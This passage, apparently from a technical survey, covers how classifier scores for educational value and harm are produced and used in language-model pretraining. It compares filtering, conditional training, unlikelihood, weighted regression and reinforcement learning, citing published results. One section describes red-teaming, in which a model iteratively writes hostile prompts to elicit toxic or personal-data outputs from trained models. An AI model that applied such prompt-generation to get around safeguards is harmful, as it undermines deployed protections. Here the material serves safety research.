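Dividing by the class total keeps a large class from dominating, but it can set the target for harm too high when harm is rare. Suppose the predicted probabilities of harm average 0.1 across the corpus. A text at 0.30, which is probably harmless, gets a target of 0.62. Every text with a prediction above the 0.1 average gets a target higher than its prediction. Meng and colleagues tested the formula on benchmarks with equally large classes, where this problem does not arise.

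Sharpening also assumes that the number is a probability that one class is correct. If 0.7 is a severity or a vote share, it may already be the right answer, and pushing it towards 1 discards the grade. If labels can overlap, a developer would have to sharpen each one separately, as a yes-or-no choice.

### How much self-training helped in LOTClass

LOTClass, a system built by Meng and colleagues, starts from class names instead of a seed set. It uses BERT, a 2018 Google language model, to find words that can replace each name, then trains BERT to recognise the contexts in which such words occur. Finally, it self-trains the model on the unlabelled corpus, updating the targets every 50 batches. The table gives accuracy in percent.

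| | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTClass before self-training | 82.2 | 86.0 | 80.2 | 85.3 |
| LOTClass after self-training | 86.4 | 91.1 | 86.5 | 91.6 |
| BERT trained on all the true labels | 94.4 | 99.3 | 94.5 | 97.2 |

Self-training closed between a third and a half of the gap to full supervision. Some of that gain may have come from training on whole documents for the first time, because the classifier had previously learned only to predict the class of single masked words. LOTClass also saved only a modest amount of labelling. On AG News, which has four topics, it did about as well as BERT trained on 48 labelled articles per topic, and a person could label those 192 articles in a day.

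Meng and colleagues report that soft targets were consistently better and more stable than hard labels, but they give no figures. They suggest that hard labels spread errors more easily because using them means treating confident predictions as the truth. Repeated sharpening also pushes labels close to 0 or 1, but over several rounds, during which training on other texts can still correct a doubtful label.

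Self-training did not seem to help when it started from a cruder classifier, probably because that classifier was already confident about its wrong labels. The classifier, a BERT model, had learned to put every article containing the word "sports" under sports, including one about a mobile phone that "sports" a built-in hard disk. It had learned to do the same for the other topics.

### When theory predicts an improvement

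Self-training adds no information about the true labels, so any improvement has to come from the structure of the unlabelled text. Mathematical guarantees generally rest on four assumptions:

- Similar texts mostly have the same true label.
- Within each group of similar texts, the first classifier is right more often than it is wrong.
- The texts in a group are connected closely enough for correct labels to spread from some to the rest.
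- The retrained classifier has to treat similar texts alike, so it cannot simply memorise every pseudo-label.

An idealised example shows why accuracy within each group matters. Suppose a corpus contains ten equally large groups of similar threats. The classifier recognises 80% of the threats in nine groups and 40% in the tenth, which consists of sarcastic threats, so its overall recall is 76%. If retraining gives every threat in a group the label that the classifier originally gave most of them, recall rises to 100% in the nine groups and falls to zero in the tenth. Overall recall is now 90%, but the classifier labels every sarcastic threat harmless with high confidence.

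A developer who checks only overall accuracy would consider this a success. The developer needs labelled examples of sarcastic threats to notice the problem, and including such examples in the seed set might have prevented it.

### A large teacher and a small student

In self-training, the teacher and the student are the same kind of model, so the student can only build on what the seed set and the unlabelled text contain. A large language model used as the teacher has learned much more about language and the world, and a small classifier trained on its labels can pick up some of that knowledge. One round of labelling and training is usually enough. Because machine labels are cheap, the large model often grades far more than a few thousand texts.

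The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started from FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of web text, and used Meta's Llama 3 70B to grade 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They tried several prompts and got the best results from one that adds up points for separate criteria. The prompt also has the model justify its score in up to 100 words before giving it. They told the model to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers.

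The student is a linear regression on top of Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, a small embedding model. The researchers kept the embedding model frozen, trained the regression on 410,000 of the grades, and used the other 50,000 for validation. They then ran the finished classifier on all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

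At a threshold of 3, the classifier's F1 was 82%. If its precision and recall were both 82%, nearly one in five of the pages it kept would have a Llama grade below 3. The F1 measures agreement with Llama's grades, and people can grade pages lower than Llama does.

The selection still helped. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance between results on such tests and results on tests that depend less on knowledge.

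Filtering for educational value also changed the mix of topics, favouring pages on education, history and politics over pages on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted scientific papers better than the FineWeb model did, with a perplexity of 10.2 compared with 12.2 (lower is better), but predicted Reddit posts worse, at 29.9 compared with 23.8. The classifier's score also depends on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, pages from all 26 subject areas scored higher after being rewritten in the style of Wikipedia.

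### A harm score from 0 to 5

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used the same approach to score harm, and then trained a family of models called SafeLM with the help of the scores. Their rubric is not additive. It tells the grader to assign the highest level that applies:

- 0: nothing unsafe
- 1: mild profanity, or a passing mention of alcohol
- 2: minor personal insults, or mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer
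- 3: stereotypes about social groups, non-graphic sexual content or moderate violence
- 4: slurs, extremist beliefs, or encouragement of violence or self-harm
- 5: hate speech, threats, instructions for harmful acts, or personal data disclosed without consent

Scoring a page by its most harmful part works better than adding points, since a page with one paragraph of bomb-making instructions should not score low because the rest is harmless. But the scale reduces different kinds of harm to one number. Detailed medical advice that could hurt someone and a page of racial slurs both get a 4. The grader gives a short reason with each score, such as "financial advice", but the classifier learns to predict only the score.

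*Safety Pretraining* is inconsistent about the size of its seed set. The abstract mentions 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, but the appendix lists about 39,000 training texts and uses GPT-4o-mini's scores as the reference. Of these texts, 30,000 are pages from FineWeb, most of them harmless. The other 9,000 come in equal parts from the forum 4chan, ToxiGen (a dataset of toxic statements) and a collection of toxic comments released by Jigsaw. The researchers added these 9,000 texts because FineWeb had already been filtered and contained few seriously harmful pages.

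Like FineWeb-Edu's classifier, these classifiers have a linear layer on top of an embedding model, but training adjusted the embedding model as well as the final layer. They also choose among six classes instead of predicting a number, which Maini and colleagues found worked better than regression. A regression gives the same 2.5 to a page that is clearly between 2 and 3 and to one that could equally be 0 or 5, while six class probabilities distinguish these cases. The drawback is that the usual loss for separate classes ignores their order, so it penalizes mistaking a 5 for a 0 no more than mistaking it for a 4.

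Third, because most pages score 0, the researchers multiplied the loss on all other pages by a factor λ, which they set to 100 for the larger embedding models. This increases recall but distorts the probabilities. If a text has a true probability p of scoring above 0, the weighted loss is lowest when the classifier predicts

λp / (λp + 1 − p)

With λ = 100, a text with a 1% chance of scoring above 0 gets a prediction of about 50%. A developer who wants to use these outputs as probabilities would have to undo the weighting first.

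The researchers also had language models score pages directly with the rubric, but some of the smaller models did this badly. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, and the smallest Qwen model gave Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for "illegal activity". For the final score, the researchers took the higher of the scores from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and a classifier built on gte-base, a 137-million-parameter embedding model. When a page was too long for the embedding model, they split the text into chunks and used the highest chunk score.

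The table compares some of the scorers with GPT-4o-mini's labels on held-out web pages. "Recall at 1" is the share of pages labelled 1 or higher that the scorer also put at 1 or higher, and "recall at 3" is the same for 3. F1 is averaged over the six classes.

| Scorer | F1 | Recall at 1 | Recall at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | 10% | 26% |
| gte-base | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
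| gte-large | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of Qwen and gte-base | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

Using the higher of the two scores catches more harmful pages than either scorer alone, but it also overrates more harmless pages, so its F1 is lower than gte-base's. Maini and colleagues accepted this because they wanted as little harmful text as possible among the pages scored 0. The combined scorer missed only 5% of the pages with any harm, but it gave too low a score to a quarter of the pages that should have scored 3 or above.

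Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, has low recall partly because it gives a yes-or-no verdict under its own rules, which don't require it to flag mild profanity. The figures at 3 are imprecise. Nearly all of them are fractions of 151, so the test probably included about 151 such pages, and the difference between gte-base and gte-large would be only four pages. All of these figures measure agreement with another model.

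The researchers released a different scorer from the one they used on SafeLM's training data. The public version is built on gte-large, so later audits of it do not directly measure the errors in that data.

### Labelling many properties at once

A corpus with one score per page is useful for only one purpose. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a corpus of 23.6 billion documents, each labeled in 12 categories, including subject, type of page, educational level, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. In each category, a document has one main label and can have a second, so an article can be labeled as both chemistry and medicine. However, the labels are hard, with no probabilities attached.

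The teacher was Qwen 2.5 32B, which labelled about 105 million documents. The developers measured its agreement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means two labellers agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. Two answers counted as agreeing if they had at least one label in common. On random pages, the teacher's κ averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.52 for technical correctness to 0.88 for broad subject and educational level. A larger teacher was not always better. Qwen 2.5 72B reached only 0.70, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.80 but was too slow.

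The student, with 0.5 billion parameters, had an average κ only 0.03 below the teacher's. More labels would probably not have helped, because agreement was similar with 12 billion and 82 billion tokens of training text. On depth of reasoning and technical correctness, the student agreed with the two reference models more than its teacher did. This can happen because a student that learns from many examples averages out the teacher's random errors, though not its consistent ones.

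The student labelled 50 times as fast as its teacher, mostly because its answers were shorter. Switching to the smaller model, with the same prompt and output, made labelling only 3.6 times as fast. Shortening the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times as fast. Removing the prompt, which the student didn't need after training, gave a further factor of 1.4. Replacing written answers with a classification layer would have made labelling 2.7 times faster still, and would also have supplied the probabilities that these labels lack.

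With such labels, a developer can select text for a new purpose without training another classifier. In a test on the teacher's labels, selecting documents with the subject "mathematics" kept 0.5% of a sample and found 98% of the pages from 42 mathematics websites that people had vetted. A simple word-based classifier had to keep 48% of the sample to find as many.

The benefits for the trained models are less clear. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that accuracy on science and technology questions was 24.5% higher than with the best existing dataset, rising from 27.7% to 34.5%. But that result came from selecting documents with both the category labels and an existing quality classifier. Selecting with the category labels alone gave 29.1%, and guessing on these four-choice questions gives about 25%.

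Newer projects vary the same method. For a German corpus, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trains three separate regression models, for coherence, information value and educational quality, on Llama 3.3 70B's grades of the same 500,000 pages. The two smaller models considered as teachers, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, were weaker on average. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* adds topic, format and educational level to the quality score. *LittleLearner* bases its grading prompts on American school standards and uses software to improve their wording automatically. The original FineWeb-Edu prompt is still in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, from October 2026, adds only information about the page's language to it.

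### What scoring costs compared with training

A standard rule of thumb gives a rough estimate. Reading one token takes a model about 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. A scorer with n parameters that reads S tokens therefore needs this share of the compute for training a model with N parameters on T tokens:

scoring / training = 2nS / 6NT

The table applies the formula to four sizes of scorer. In the "best tenth" columns, the scorer reads ten tokens for every one the developer keeps for training.

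| Scorer | 1.7B model, all text | 1.7B model, best tenth | 70B model, all text | 70B model, best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 2% | 20% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.5B | 10% | 98% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 7B | 137% | 1,370% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 70B | 1,370% | 13,700% | 33% | 330% |

These estimates leave out the grading prompt and any text the scorer writes. The speeds in *Essential-Web v1.0* show that these can take more compute than reading the document.

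Penedo and colleagues report that scoring all 15 trillion tokens for FineWeb-Edu with a classifier took 6,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H100s. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak, training a 70-billion-parameter model once on the 1.3 trillion tokens they kept would take about 380,000 GPU hours, so scoring adds less than 2%. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 9,300 hours, so scoring adds almost two thirds. Having Llama 3 70B read all 15 trillion tokens instead would take about 1.5 million hours, four times as long as training the larger model.

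Essential AI's corpus shows a similar saving in computing time. The student needed about 90,000 chip-hours on AMD's MI300X. The teacher, at its measured speed of 1.4 documents a second per chip, would have needed about 4.7 million chip-hours.

Developers of small models have less compute to spare for scoring. Maini and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to score text for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so by this estimate scoring each token took more compute than training on it once. Using that much compute makes sense mainly if the scores are reused for several models. When researchers publish their scores, as Essential AI did, others don't have to compute them again.

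A developer can also save computation by storing each document's embedding. In a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's, the embedding model does nearly all the computation, and the final layer only takes a weighted sum. With stored embeddings, adding a label for a new kind of harm requires only a new seed set and a new final layer, as long as the embedding model stays frozen and its embeddings already capture that kind of harm.

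## By what training objectives can a label change a model's behaviour?

A score changes a model only if it enters the training objective, the quantity that training tries to raise. In ordinary pretraining, the objective is the log-probability of the corpus:

objective = log p(x_1) + log p(x_2) + log p(x_3) + …

Here x_1, x_2 and so on are sentences, and p(x) is the probability the model assigns to sentence x given the text before it. The sum weights every sentence equally, whatever its score. The alternatives for a fixed corpus all modify this sum. Their formulas below follow *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the first study to compare them side by side.

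Suppose a classifier scores three comments on a lecture for toxicity, giving "He ran a little over time" 0.1, "Only a fool would have booked him" 0.5, and "Shut up, you worthless idiot" 0.9. The reward R is the negative of the score, so the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9. The table uses a threshold of −0.4, a scale of 0.5 for the two regression methods, and an expected reward of −0.5 for methods that need one.

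| Method | −0.1 ("over time") | −0.5 ("fool") | −0.9 ("idiot") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | weight 1 | weight 1 | weight 1 |
| Filtering | keep | drop | drop |
| Conditional training | "good" token | "bad" token | "bad" token |
| Unlikelihood | raise probability | lower probability | lower probability |
| Reward-weighted regression | weight 0.82 | weight 0.37 | weight 0.17 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | weight 2.23 | weight 1.00 | weight 0.45 |
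| Reinforcement learning | push of +0.4 | no push | push of −0.4 |

### Filtering

Filtering drops text whose reward does not exceed a threshold t:

objective = log p(x) if R(x) > t, otherwise 0

Filtering reduces the grade to a yes or no. It keeps a text graded −0.39 at full weight and drops one graded −0.41, but it treats the "fool" and "idiot" sentences alike.

Developers usually filter whole documents by average reward, which causes further errors. If the three comments formed one document, its average would be −0.5, and the filter would discard the harmless remark too. But a document with nine sentences at −0.01 and one at −0.9 averages about −0.1, so it stays in the corpus.

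### Conditional training

Conditional training keeps all the text and puts a control token c in front of each sentence:

objective = log p(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, …)

In the simplest version, c is a "good" token if the reward reaches the threshold and a "bad" token otherwise. To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" token and prevents the model from producing the "bad" one.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why the token helps. A model without labels has to guess from the context what kind of text it is continuing, and its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

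p(word | context) = p(word | context, good) × p(good | context) + p(word | context, bad) × p(bad | context)

Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.1% in good text and 20% in bad text, and a heated thread makes bad text 30% likely. The model then gives the insult a probability of about 6%. Adding the "good" token lowers this to 0.1%, because the model no longer needs to infer from the thread whether the text is good or bad. In practice the thread still has some influence, since a model seldom learns to rely on the token completely.

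After the "good" token, a perfectly trained model would start a document with the same kinds of sentences that a filter with the same threshold would have kept. Unlike a model trained only on the filtered data, it also learns vocabulary, facts and grammar from the rest of the corpus, but it can still write the "idiot" sentence if someone manages to request bad text.

### Unlikelihood

Unlikelihood training treats good sentences normally but lowers the probability of each token in the bad ones:

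objective = sum of log p(x) over good sentences + α × sum of log(1 − p(token)) over tokens in bad sentences

The coefficient α weights the second term. If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 20% after "you worthless", that term is log 0.8, or −0.22. At 1% it is only −0.01, so lowering the probability further can raise the term only slightly.

However, the formula applies to every token in the sentence, so it also lowers the probability of "you" after "Shut up,", although the word is harmless. Like the other threshold methods, it treats the "fool" and "idiot" sentences the same.

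### Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression keeps the grade by multiplying each sentence's log-probability by a weight:

objective = sum of log p(x) × exp(R(x) / β)

The scale β determines how much the grade matters.

| Scale β | Weight at −0.1 | Weight at −0.5 | Weight at −0.9 | First weight ÷ last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 2,981 |
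| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The method resembles filtering when the scale is small and ordinary pretraining when it is large. The weights are always positive, so the model still learns to imitate the "idiot" sentence, only less strongly. If the scores are calibrated probabilities of harm, a natural alternative is to weight each text by one minus its score, which gives weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. These are the shares of texts with each score that would remain, on average, if a developer knew the true labels and removed every harmful text.

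Advantage-weighted regression compares the reward with what the context would suggest. A small extra layer on the language model predicts the reward at each token. This prediction is the value V, and R − V is the advantage:

objective = α × sum of log p(token) × exp((R − V) / β) − (1 − α) × sum of (V − R)²

The second part trains the value prediction, and α balances the two parts. In a heated thread with V at −0.5, the three sentences get weights of 2.23, 1.00 and 0.45. In a polite article with V at −0.1, they get 1.00, 0.45 and 0.20. The "fool" sentence therefore counts more than twice as much in the thread, where it is no worse than expected.

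### Reinforcement learning on the score

Reinforcement learning uses samples of the model's own writing instead of a fixed corpus, and raises the average of

R(x) − β log(p(x) / p_0(x))

where p_0 is the model before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that model. It averages out to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

Apart from the penalty, each sample changes the model in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. With a baseline of −0.5, training makes the first sentence more likely and the third less likely, and the second has no effect. This objective uses the full grade, so a sentence at −0.9 changes the model twice as much as one at −0.7.

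If training reached the best possible result, the new probabilities would be proportional to p_0(x) × exp(R(x) / β). If the original model wrote our three sentences equally often, then with β = 0.5 the trained model would write them 61%, 27% and 12% of the time.

These are the weights of reward-weighted regression, rescaled to add up to 1. In theory, the two methods have the same target when the original model matches the corpus and the scales are equal. In practice, regression can use scores computed in advance, while reinforcement learning has to run the classifier throughout training to score the new text the model produces.

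### Korbak and colleagues' comparison

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch. Each run used 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of computation at this model size. They tested ordinary pretraining and the five alternatives for a fixed corpus on three tasks:

- **Toxicity.** Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier, scored each sentence in 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large text collection. The reward was the negative of the predicted probability of toxicity.
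- **Personal data.** A detector called Scrubadub searched text from the same collection for items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. The reward was the negative of the number of items per character.
- **Code style.** A program called pycodestyle checked 1.5 million Python files, line by line, against PEP 8, the language's style guide. The reward was the negative of the number of violations per character.

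To test each model, the researchers generated 4,096 short texts and averaged their scores. They also measured the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, as a rough indicator of general ability. This measure favours ordinary pretraining, because that is how OpenAI trained GPT-3.

Conditional training reduced average toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. It had the best combination of low toxicity and closeness to GPT-3. On the other two tasks, no method beat it on both measures. The scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, so more data would probably have lowered them further.

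Filtering was generally the closest competitor and produced the fewest style violations in code. But on personal data and code style, it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method did. Unlikelihood greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on the other two tasks. The two regression methods reduced unwanted text only slightly.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table shows the average scores of models from the toxicity and personal-data experiments.

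| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression lost most of the benefit of pretraining in the toxicity experiment. Conditional training hardly lowered scores on these tests. It did worse on HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work. Ordinary pretraining beat it there, and filtering and both regression methods matched or beat it.

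### Attacks on the trained models

The models might behave well without a prompt but still respond badly to hostile prompts. To test this, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, write prompts likely to produce bad responses. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT wrote 20 new prompts, with some of the most successful prompts so far as examples. They repeated this procedure ten times for each model.

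On toxicity and personal data, the average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower with conditional training than with ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. For every method, scores rose with each round without levelling off.

The results are less favourable for the worst prompts. The most effective prompt against the ordinary toxicity model had an average response score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. For personal data, conditional training lowered the average score, but the most effective prompt scored 0.036 against the ordinary model and 0.058 against the conditional one. This prompt was a list of email addresses, which the model presumably continued. For code style, the figures were 0.41 and 0.71, although these include violations in the prompt itself.

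### Labels from the start or only at the end

Most developers pretrain a model normally and correct its behaviour afterwards. To imitate this, Korbak and colleagues took models pretrained normally on 50% or 90% of the data and used each labelling method for the rest. Conditional training from the start clearly beat the best of these models on toxicity and personal data. Its personal-data score was 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when labels covered the second half of the data and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Attacks on the personal-data model trained with labels from the start needed ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

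The researchers suggest that a model finds it easier to learn good behaviour from the beginning than to unlearn bad behaviour later. But the models with labels from the start also saw two or ten times as much labelled text, and the experiment can't rule out this simpler explanation. The models that got labels later had another disadvantage, because adding new control tokens to a trained model made it worse for the first 100 million tokens or so, about a third of the shorter fine-tuning run.

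The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, the usual method for this later stage, because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning when the researchers tried it.

### The grade or the objective?

Conditional training, which reduced the continuous score to two tokens, did best, while the two regression methods that kept the grade did poorly. The experiment never changed the number of grades while keeping the objective the same, so these results don't show that grades are useless.

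The settings may also explain the poor results. For toxicity, both regression methods used a scale of 1. With rewards between −1 and 0, the weights in reward-weighted regression can only range from 0.37 to 1, so the most toxic sentence still counts more than a third as much as one with a reward of 0.

Differences among mild texts almost vanish at that scale. Sentences with scores of 0.0005 and 0.01 get weights of 0.9995 and 0.990. Conditional training used a threshold of 0.00056, which separates them. Only about the cleanest 5% of sentences received the "good" token, and all three of our example sentences would have received the "bad" one. Since ordinary models had an average score of just 0.0141, separating clean text from very clean text may have mattered more than the number of labels.

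On personal data, the labels barely affected reward-weighted regression. One phone number in a 100-character sentence gives a reward of −0.01, which becomes a weight of 0.999 at the chosen scale of 10. The researchers tried several scales and chose this one by balancing the reduction in unwanted text against general ability, so stronger weighting may have had drawbacks.

In the toxicity experiment, the methods also differed in batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update. It was 1,024 for the regression methods and 64 for the others, so the regression models got one sixteenth as many updates from the same data. In the personal-data experiment, every method used 64, and advantage-weighted regression scored slightly higher on GLUE than ordinary pretraining. The large losses in the toxicity experiment therefore look more like a result of undertraining than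 of graded labels.

### The same scorer as teacher and judge

Korbak and colleagues also used the same scorer to label the training text and to judge the results, so their test can't reveal the scorer's mistakes. The same problem arises when developers both filter and test with Perspective. The drop in the Detoxify score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 shows that the model learned what Detoxify measures, but a reader might see a smaller improvement. The problem is less serious for code style, because pycodestyle checks explicit rules.

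*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) avoids this circularity by using web addresses as labels. The researchers trained models on documents preceded by their addresses, without using Detoxify. Putting Wikipedia's address at the start of the prompt then lowered the toxicity scores that Detoxify gave the output. The address also lowered the scores of a model with ordinary pretraining, but by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from prompting with a reputable source, and some from training with the labels.

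### Quark: sorting rewards into several levels

Conditional training with more than two grades is older than this comparison. In 2022, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, combined it with the sampling used in reinforcement learning. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model writes continuations of some prompts, and a classifier scores them.
2. The researchers sort all the samples so far by reward and divide them into K equal groups, each with its own control token.
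3. The model trains on samples from every group, with the group's token in front. It then uses the token for the best group to write the next samples.

For a prompt x, a continuation y and a group token r_k, the objective is

log p(y | x, r_k) − β × sum over tokens of KL(p_0 ‖ p)

where the penalty again keeps the model close to its starting point. With three groups, each of our example sentences would get its own token. The tokens record rank rather than distance, however, so rewards of −0.88, −0.89 and −0.90 would get the same three tokens. The best group can also consist of bad text if all the samples are bad.

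Lu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 Large with five groups and rewards from Perspective. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The first column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic according to Perspective. The second gives perplexity, where lower means more fluent.

| Model | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
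|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

So reinforcement learning on a toxicity score can work well, even though Korbak's team got poor results from it at a smaller scale.

Perspective again supplied the training labels and scored the results, so Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare the outputs. The raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They found Quark less toxic than PPO in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. They were also evenly split between Quark and a GPT-2 with extra training on non-toxic text, although that model had a 36% chance of producing at least one continuation in 25 that Perspective scored as toxic. Counting the worst of 25 attempts may explain part of the discrepancy. On a second set of prompts, for story writing, the raters found Quark less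 toxic than both PPO and the GPT-2 with extra training.

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of groups from three to nine. More groups gave lower toxicity and slightly less fluent text. Stricter selection, rather than finer grades, could account for the whole effect, because the best group contains the top third of the samples when there are three groups and the top ninth when there are nine.

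In another test, training only on the best group reduced toxicity further, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. This is a reason to keep the worse groups in the training data. For a public release, the researchers suggest deleting the parameters for the worst groups' tokens, so that users can't simply request toxic text.

### SteerLM: several graded attributes at once

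NVIDIA's SteerLM, from 2023, extended conditional training to several overlapping grades. The developers train an attribute prediction model on human ratings of answers, covering properties such as quality, helpfulness and humour. This model then grades a larger set of answers, and the language model learns to write an answer given the question and the grades. At generation, the user or developer chooses the grades, such as high helpfulness and low humour.

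*HelpSteer* (2023) applies this method to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using a 13-billion-parameter model to predict nine attributes on scales from 0 to 4. This allows much more precise requests than a single "good" token, but the attributes have almost two million possible combinations, most of which will never occur in training. Some also make little sense, such as an answer that is completely incorrect but maximally helpful.

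Asking for a grade doesn't guarantee an answer that deserves it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method never checks whether the answers match the requested values. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, generates several answers and trains the model towards those that the attribute model considers a better match. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of an answer y to a question x, given attributes a, is

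p(y | a, x) ∝ p(a | x, y) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right comes from the attribute model, so its errors affect the correction as well.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found another problem. Its version of SteerLM moved far from the original model and had a very high perplexity. This implementation differed from NVIDIA's, so the method itself may not be at fault.

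### Do more grades help?

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled test in *Beyond URLs*. They trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with each page's educational score placed before its text. One version used the rounded score, which has only three levels because FineWeb-Edu excludes pages below 3. The other used the score multiplied by ten with the decimals then removed, so a page at 3.47 got the label 34. Both versions used the same scorer, text and objective.

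In the new experiment, the model with fine grades needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, the average accuracy on nine tests was 47.3% with fine grades, 46.6% with coarse grades and 46.7% with no grades. An earlier study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), also used the educational score as a prefix, but without a comparable speed-up.

The difference between fine and coarse grades is small, and about two thirds of it comes from one test of common-sense questions. The fine-grade result is an average over three runs, while the coarse-grade result apparently comes from one. When the researchers put the score after the page, so that the model had to predict it, coarse grades did slightly better, at 47.1% compared with 46.8%. They left the label empty during testing, so the experiment measures whether grades help a model learn, not whether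 the model can write text of a requested grade.

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared five quality labels, from "low" to "high", with written critiques of one or two sentences. They labelled only the mathematics and code in a training mixture and continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model. On eight tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge, the average score was 46.8% without labels, 53.1% with the five labels and 55.7% with critiques.

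Training with five labels gave much better results than training with none, but the advantage of critiques over five labels is less certain. The models were also given prefixes in the test, such as "High quality content." The model trained without labels had never seen such critiques in training, yet its average rose from 46.8% to 49.6% when critiques replaced the simple labels in the test. That 2.8-point gain is about the same as the 2.6-point advantage of critiques over the five labels, which could therefore come from more effective prompts rather than richer training labels. The experiment didn't include a version with two labels, so it doesn't show whether five are better than two.

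None of these tests measured harmful behaviour. An experiment to settle the matter for toxicity would train otherwise identical models with two, five and perhaps twenty grades from the same classifier. It would have to keep the share of text in the best grade the same and use a different judge to rate the output.

Castillo and colleagues increased the number of labelled properties instead of the number of grades. Choosing a few labels before pretraining is risky, because a developer who later needs a different one has to repeat pretraining. They therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, to label each short segment of text automatically. Their 3-billion-parameter model accepts 844 features, and a developer can request each one, exclude it or leave it unspecified.

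The features enter through a separate part of the network that the text can't alter. This is meant to stop a hostile prompt from overriding the label. Castillo and colleagues report that the model resisted such prompts much better than Qwen 2.5 3B, an open model of similar size, and that a smaller version also beat a comparable model without the separate part. The autoencoder produces graded activations, but the training labels record only whether a feature was active at all.

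## Does labelling harmful text before pretraining make a model less harmful?

Korbak and colleagues found that control tokens made models with 124 million parameters write much less toxic text, but those models were not trained to be assistants. A developer needs to know whether labels in the pretraining data still matter after a larger model has learned to follow instructions, and whether they help when a user deliberately asks for something harmful.

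### Early uses in LaMDA and PaLM 2

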